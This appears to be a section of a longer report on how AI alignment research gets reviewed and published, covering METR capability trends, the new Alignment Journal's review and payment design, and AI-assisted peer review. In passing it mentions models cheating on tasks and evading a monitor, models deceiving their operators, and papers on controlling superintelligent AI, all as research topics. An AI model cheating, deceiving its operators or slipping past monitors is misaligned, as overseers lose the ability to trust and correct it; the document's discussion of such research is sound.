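AI systems are also changing faster than a slow journal can publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

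If a top economics journal takes 24 months to accept a paper, the time horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months, will double about 6.7 times in that period and become about 100 times as long (2^6.7).

| Delay | Doublings | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, the ILIAD editors' target | 0.6 | 1.5 times as long |
| 8 months, roughly what their first issue took | 2.2 | 4.7 times as long |
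| 24 months, a top economics journal | 6.7 | About 100 times as long |

The best public models in METR's November report completed tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, models in November 2028 would complete tasks of about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Nobody knows whether it will continue, and software tasks don't test everything alignment researchers care about. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, the maximum task length would grow tenfold during a two-year review.

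This is a serious problem for papers that measure what particular models do. Suppose a team finds that a monitor catches 90 percent of a model's attempts to cheat on a task. When a journal accepts the paper two years later, hardly anyone may still use that model, and its successors may cheat in ways the monitor misses. The Unjournal's comparison of human reviewers with GPT-5.2 Pro has already become dated in the same way. An experiment's method may stay useful longer than its results, especially if its authors release code that others can use to test newer models.

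Theorems go out of date much more slowly. If the proof that UDT 1.1 tiles is correct, it will still be correct in 2028, whatever models exist by then. A theorem can become irrelevant if nobody builds anything resembling the agents it describes, and someone may prove a stronger one. AI systems that are good at mathematics could make both happen sooner. But a result that answers a question from 2009 would probably still have been relevant after two years of review.

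The ILIAD editors, who mostly publish theory, still want shorter turnaround times. They called the eight months their first issue took "silly", and "doubly so in a short-timeline world", meaning one where powerful AI arrives soon. Even correct results need to be published before the decisions they are meant to inform.

### More papers than reviewers

The second pressure is the volume of papers. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv recently decided to cap how many papers each person can submit, at a time when AI is making it much easier to produce low-quality papers. A cap limits how much one person can post, but not how many people post a few papers each. It also doesn't help readers identify the good papers among those that remain, so it may make certification more valuable without making it easier.

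Conferences also have to handle more submissions. At ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, submissions rose from just over 7,000 in 2024 to more than 11,000 in 2025. The programme of AIES (2025), a smaller conference on AI, ethics and society, shows how its organisers coped.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Programme committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 139 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 219 |
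| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 690 |

Submissions more than tripled in two years. The organisers recruited far more reviewers, so submissions per committee member fell from 2.1 in 2024 to 1.1 in 2025. They accepted about 32 percent of papers in both years. These figures don't show whether the new reviewers were as good as the old ones.

For its first issue, ILIAD tried having everyone who submitted a paper review two others, so that the number of reviewers would grow with the number of submissions. But the editors assigned papers at random, so people often had to judge work outside their expertise. Choosing reviewers by hand would fix that if there were enough experts, which is doubtful in a field as small as tiling.

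## The Alignment Journal: a formal tier designed for speed

Alignment researchers debated for at least five years whether their field needed its own journal, and in 2026 some of them started one. They pay reviewers, plan to publish a reviewer's summary with every paper, and hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

### The 2021 proposal and its critics

In 2021 a researcher proposed a Journal of AI Alignment in a post on the Alignment Forum. Conceptual papers such as *Logical Induction* were hard to get into machine learning conferences, and authors who only posted their work on arXiv or the Forum struggled to get detailed feedback. The proposed journal would have published its reviews under the reviewers' names. The researcher thought reviewers couldn't stay anonymous in such a small field anyway, having learned during a PhD to recognise those who knew the subject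 well.

Many commenters were sceptical. One, who had published a few physics papers, had received only one useful comment from referees, about a typo in an equation. The other comments were all about whether the paper deserved to be published. This commenter later warmed to peer review, if journals did it well. Another had published in specialised journals and doubted that their reviews were any deeper than informal discussion of AI safety ideas.

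The proposer replied that most of the good informal feedback was given in private documents, so newcomers without contacts didn't get it. This is a good reply, but it supports any system of public review, not just a journal.

The objection about prestige was harder to answer. One commenter argued that a journal's main job is to certify work, and that its certification means little unless people already respect the journal. Some alignment papers were getting into respected conferences such as NeurIPS. A new journal would start with no more prestige than an obscure one, and some researchers already assumed that a safety paper in an obscure journal wasn't worth reading. The new journal might also isolate alignment from the rest of AI research. Another commenter found it paradoxical to seek academic prestige for topics that people often chose because academia neglected them.

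The commenter who raised prestige thought the answer could change within about three years if conferences were rejecting many good alignment papers and the field had enough professors at leading universities. The field now has enough professors to fill much of an editorial board. The new journal's founders think conferences still serve conceptual work badly, because conferences favour short-term gains in capabilities and their reviewers are rushed.

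### Who runs it and how far it has got

Jess Riedel, who coedited the ILIAD proceedings, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly a research scientist at Australia's national IT laboratory, announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026. As managing editors, they run its operations. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the decision theorist Vanessa Kosoy, and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. For each paper, the senior editors usually recruit an action editor, who does much the same job as a coeditor at the *American Economic Review*.

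The journal also has seven advisers, who don't normally handle papers. They include Paul Christiano, who originated a widely used method of training AI models on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Unjournal's main funder, also contributed. An organisation called Principles of Intelligence hosts the project for now, but the founders expect to turn it into an independent non-profit.

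By September 2026, the editors were inviting selected authors to submit. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. Their coauthor David Reinstein is the economist who founded the Unjournal, so the alignment project is drawing directly on an experiment from economics.

That day the Alignment Journal's homepage showed four papers under review and none published. The editors had found three of the nine reviewers they wanted for those papers. These numbers are little evidence of how fast the journal will be, because it had only just opened to everyone.

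One of the four papers is about when a panel of AI systems can safely approve another AI system's actions, even if no member of the panel shares its owner's goals. Suppose a hospital cares only about cost and privacy. One AI reviewer cares only about cost and another only about privacy. An action that both approve can't leave the hospital worse off on cost or privacy than its usual practice would. If the hospital wants to allow one disapproval, it needs two reviewers who care about cost and two who care about privacy, so that at least one of each has approved. The paper proves a general version of this condition.

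Of the other three papers, one models what happens when an AI system pursues an imperfect version of human values, one extends a theorem about whether capable agents must contain a model of their world, and one reviews the weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

### From preprint to version of record

Every submission must already be public on arXiv, SSRN or one of three more specialised repositories, with the authors' names on it. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the relevant repository doesn't accept. A forum post therefore doesn't normally qualify until its author has turned it into a paper and posted that to one of the repositories.

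The Alignment Journal requires researchers to circulate a preprint before submitting, so a slow review can't keep the work from other researchers. Economists can submit a paper without releasing a working paper first, though few would want to.

The published article becomes the version of record, and its authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. Authors can submit a substantially extended version of an earlier conference or workshop paper to the journal. New theoretical results might be enough, but restoring proofs omitted from the conference version would not.

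The journal could lose some of its best submissions because of this rule. Someone who wants a job in machine learning may prefer a NeurIPS paper to one in a journal that hiring committees don't know. The founders accept that authors may be wary of committing a paper to a new journal, but they think people respect permanent publications more. They could have followed *Covid Economics* and counted everything they published as a preprint, which would have let authors publish the same paper elsewhere later. But universities would then have given less weight to an acceptance from the journal.

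After an initial screening, the editors list each paper on the website, and anyone can volunteer to review it. This should help in a field with few obvious experts, since somebody who volunteers presumably wants to read the paper. Because the list is public, outsiders can also infer a rejection when a listed paper is never published. An economist might find this alarming, though some machine learning conferences already make rejections public and, according to the Alignment Journal, feedback on the choice has been more positive than negative.

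In the tentative plans from the spring, reviewers stay anonymous during a confidential discussion with the paper's authors. The journal publishes the reviewers' names by default if it accepts the paper, and keeps them anonymous if it rejects it.

This could make reviewers too harsh, since they may be publicly embarrassed for approving a bad paper but not for blocking a good one. The founders acknowledge that a reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper without anyone finding out. The Unjournal has less of this problem because it also publishes negative evaluations.

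### What a reviewer would earn

The October homepage says that reviewers are paid, with a bonus for early reviews, but gives no amounts. In the spring the founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and published a possible formula, with base pay of $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices. An excellent review would earn double the base pay, and each week ahead of a four-week deadline would add $100. Whoever wrote the public summary would get another $300.

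For a 20-page paper, the base pay is $500 (100 + 20 × 20).

| Payment | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, plus the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Excellence | – | $500 |
| Speed | $100 | $200 |
| Public summary | – | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

Two reviewers of the first type and one of the second would cost $2,700 per paper, close to the $3,000 that the founders consider reasonable. They point out that a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so spending $3,000 on review would add 1.5 to 6 percent. But if the journal reviewed three papers for each one it published, it would spend $9,000 on reviewers per published article. The founders hadn't yet settled on an acceptance rate.

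The formula rewards speed only weakly for a journal designed to be fast. A reviewer who took the full four weeks to write an excellent review of this paper would earn $1,000, while one who wrote a standard review in a week would earn $800. Putting quality ahead of speed may be right, but a shorter deadline could save time more cheaply, as it did at the *Journal of Public Economics*.

Leaving appendices out of the page count also seems risky for a journal that wants theorems. Authors often put long proofs in an appendix, and a reviewer would earn nothing extra for checking them. The founders say they could adjust the page count in such cases.

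The founders list several other ways payment could go wrong. Reviewers may resent an editor's view that their work was merely standard, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more. Editors may favour their friends. Outsiders may think that researchers have found another way to pocket charitable money. Some of the best reviewers can't accept payment, including most staff at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and some foreign students in the US. These reviewers could choose a charity to receive the money, but the founders admit this is a much weaker incentive.

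### The trial at ODYSSEY

The founders had already offered to pay reviewers for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 ILIAD conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing the public summary. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, which implies that about half of the reviews counted as excellent. Including the summary, reviewing and summarizing a paper cost about $850.

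The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond in discussions after the conference. The founders suggest that paying for prompt discussion as well as prompt reports may help. They couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline, and when they described the trial they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought. The trial also had no speed bonus, so it can't show whether one works.

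Still, the pattern should worry anyone who hopes to publish papers in a month, since revisions were also the biggest cause of the slowdown at the economics journals. The proposed speed bonus covers only the part of the process that already went well at ODYSSEY. The founders hope that bonuses will also speed up replies to authors, but the published formula doesn't include a bonus for faster replies.

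Authors can cause delays too, as they do in economics, and the journal's founders hope that deadlines for periodic awards will encourage authors to work faster. The founders also want the discussion to work more like a private forum, where an editor doesn't have to approve each step. Reviewers would be able to ask a question before writing a long report based on a misunderstanding. In the spring, the founders still had no policy for limiting the number of revisions.

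A one-month schedule leaves very little time for this. If reviewers use the full four weeks, the month is over before the authors reply. Even if they take only two, that leaves two weeks to discuss the paper, revise it, agree on the summary and publish. The founders call the goal ambitious and don't expect to reach it at first. Three months would still be far faster than economics journals, and probably more realistic for a paper whose proofs need checking.

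### What a reviewer abstract adds

The public summary, which the founders first called a reviewer abstract and now call a review summary, appears alongside the authors' abstract. One reviewer writes it, drawing on the whole discussion. At ODYSSEY, the editors suggested 150 to 500 words and asked reviewers to describe weaknesses specifically. For example, "the proof assumes that the agent never forgets anything" is more useful than "the proof is weak" because readers can decide whether the assumption matters to them.

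Rif A. Saurous wrote one for an ODYSSEY paper called *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*. In the paper, a hypothetical AI model has limited capacity, which can go to circuits that each help with one task or to larger ones that help with every task. According to the authors' abstract, general abilities emerge abruptly once the model reaches a certain size.

Saurous explains the result and calls it potentially surprising, but adds that the paper doesn't model learning. The authors calculate the best way to divide up the capacity without accounting for training, the supply of data or the cost of computing. The paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once, and nobody knows which values of its parameters are realistic. Someone who read only the authors' abstract could easily think the paper showed how real language models acquire general abilities, but Saurous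 makes clear that it is a mathematical account of how they might.

An anonymous reviewer of another paper, on random neural networks, wrote that the main result, though useful, was a fairly straightforward extension of earlier work, which authors rarely say about their own theorems.

The summaries should also warn readers when authors haven't shared the code or data needed to reproduce a result. Politicians who read such a warning on Reinhart and Rogoff's article in 2010 would have known that outsiders couldn't check the calculation, though they might not have cared.

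The authors don't have to agree with the summary. If they can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper, and then nothing is published. The founders expected arguments about this at ODYSSEY and saw very few. But reviewers who know that the authors can withdraw may soften a criticism so that everyone's work isn't wasted. Rejected papers don't get a summary, so the public never sees the reviews that describe the most serious problems.

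### Which forum posts still have no formal tier

The Alignment Journal seeks claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A contribution could be a theorem, a formal framework or a conceptual argument precise enough that it could be shown to be wrong. A paper must be correct and improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. It should also be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now.

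The editors don't require strict novelty, and they would like more negative results. A researcher who spent a year failing to formalise an idea could publish the failure if they could explain it. Economics might benefit from a similar policy, since failed projects in the field often never become even working papers.

But the scope leaves out much of what people post on the forums.

| Forum post | Could a paper based on it fit? |
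|---|---|
| A proof about how an agent makes decisions | Yes |
| A counterexample to a published guarantee | Yes |
| An experiment on misalignment in a leading AI model | Yes, if it is rigorous and supports a broader claim |
| A measurement of how often one model cheats | Not without a theoretical or conceptual advance |
| A report of what someone found inside a model | Only with a formal claim about what such findings can establish |
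| A new benchmark or dataset | No |
| A research agenda or position essay | Only with a strong technical or conceptual contribution |
| A survey of other people's work | Only if the synthesis is deep |
| An argument about AI governance | Unlikely for now |

Much of the excluded work can go to machine learning conferences, whose reviewers like benchmarks. There are fewer venues for essays on strategy and governance. Forum comments may be enough review for some of these essays, since advice about what a company should do next month shouldn't have to wait for referees.

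The scope also suits a journal that can't yet publish in a month, because theorems go out of date slowly. But it leaves out some of the results that policymakers most need checked quickly, such as how often a model now in use deceives its operators. A fast service for these would probably look more like *Covid Economics* or the Unjournal than like a journal of theory.

In early discussions, the founders also said they had no plans to publish replications of empirical work at launch. They wanted a narrow, mostly theoretical scope, and one of them thought replications mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. That view seems optimistic given how many coding errors economists have found in published papers. The journal's later scope includes refutations of published results, so a replication might qualify if it refutes the original finding.

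The journal pays reviewers but not authors. It could therefore have done little about the long wait for someone to turn the posts on updateless decision theory into a paper, except give an author a better reason to start.

### How the founders think it could fail

When the founders announced the journal, they said it could fail. If they ran it badly, it could become a bottleneck where researchers chase status, make good research harder to find, or waste people's time. It could also get in the way of other efforts to improve review. They promised to publish their turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's feedback was good. Accepted papers will stay online even if the journal closes.

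Those figures would be more useful if they covered every submission, and not just the accepted papers, as economics journals' figures often do.

The 2021 worry about prestige also remains. The founders' answer is to set a modest bar for acceptance and recognise the best papers with awards, so that a good paper wouldn't have to wait while editors decided whether it was historic. But they admit that a few editors would then control most of the journal's prestige by choosing the awards, a process less transparent than review and harder to appeal against.

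Respected editors can make people take a new journal seriously for a year or two. After that, its reputation will depend on its papers. A well-known researcher with a permanent job can risk sending it a good paper now, while a PhD student may have to wait until its reputation is clearer.

Conflicts of interest could become a problem too. Several of the editors and advisers work at AI companies, and the journal's spring plans left the conflict-of-interest policy undecided. When a reader asked about funding from AI companies, one of the founders replied that the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit, though personal donations from employees might be acceptable. The policy will need to cover editors as well as donors, since a paper showing that one company's safety method can't work could easily reach an editor who works there.

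### AI in the review process

The founders don't plan to restrict AI use by authors, editors or reviewers. All three are responsible for any mistakes they pass on, and reviewers must say whether they used AI. The Alignment Journal compares repeating a language model's error to repeating something false that a colleague said.

They most want to develop a tool that finds reviewers. Standard software looks for people who cite each other, so it can miss two groups who study the same problem in different words. A language model might recognise that an economist and an alignment researcher both work on how to reward an agent whose actions nobody can fully observe. A bad suggestion does almost no harm, because the editor can ignore it.

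They are also working on a system that checks new submissions for mistakes an editor could easily confirm. At first it would only advise the editor. If it proved accurate, it might send a paper straight back to its authors, who could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problems.

Later in the process, reviewers might get a report from a specialised AI service such as Refine, which takes about half an hour and costs $30 to $50 per paper. They would see it only after writing their own, so that it didn't steer their first impressions. This order is sensible if the journal wants independent opinions, but a reviewer could spend hours finding an error that the software had already caught.

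Large conferences have tested similar tools. AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review at its 2026 conference one labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They complained most about the AI's poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. Only 13.8 percent of reviewers said that the AI review had changed their evaluation.

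The trial's researchers also planted known errors in accepted papers to see whether AI would find them. Their full system, which reviewed each paper in several stages, found about 21 percentage points more of the errors than a single request to a language model. They didn't give human reviewers the same papers, so the test can't show whether people would have found more.

At another conference, ICLR 2025, an AI system suggested improvements to more than 20,000 human reviews. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the new one 89 percent of the time. The Alignment Journal's founders may try this later, with an editor checking the suggestions first.

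Newer evidence suggests that these plans may give AI too small a role. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts, which editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. The paper is dated 22 October, the day the alignment journal opened to everyone.

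If this holds for alignment papers, paying someone $600 for a standard review will be hard to justify. The journal might still need people to decide which results deserve attention and to sign the public summary. With so few papers under review, the editors could test fairly cheaply whether the same is true of alignment papers. They could buy an AI report on each submission, keep it hidden until the human reviews were in, and count the serious errors that only the humans had found.
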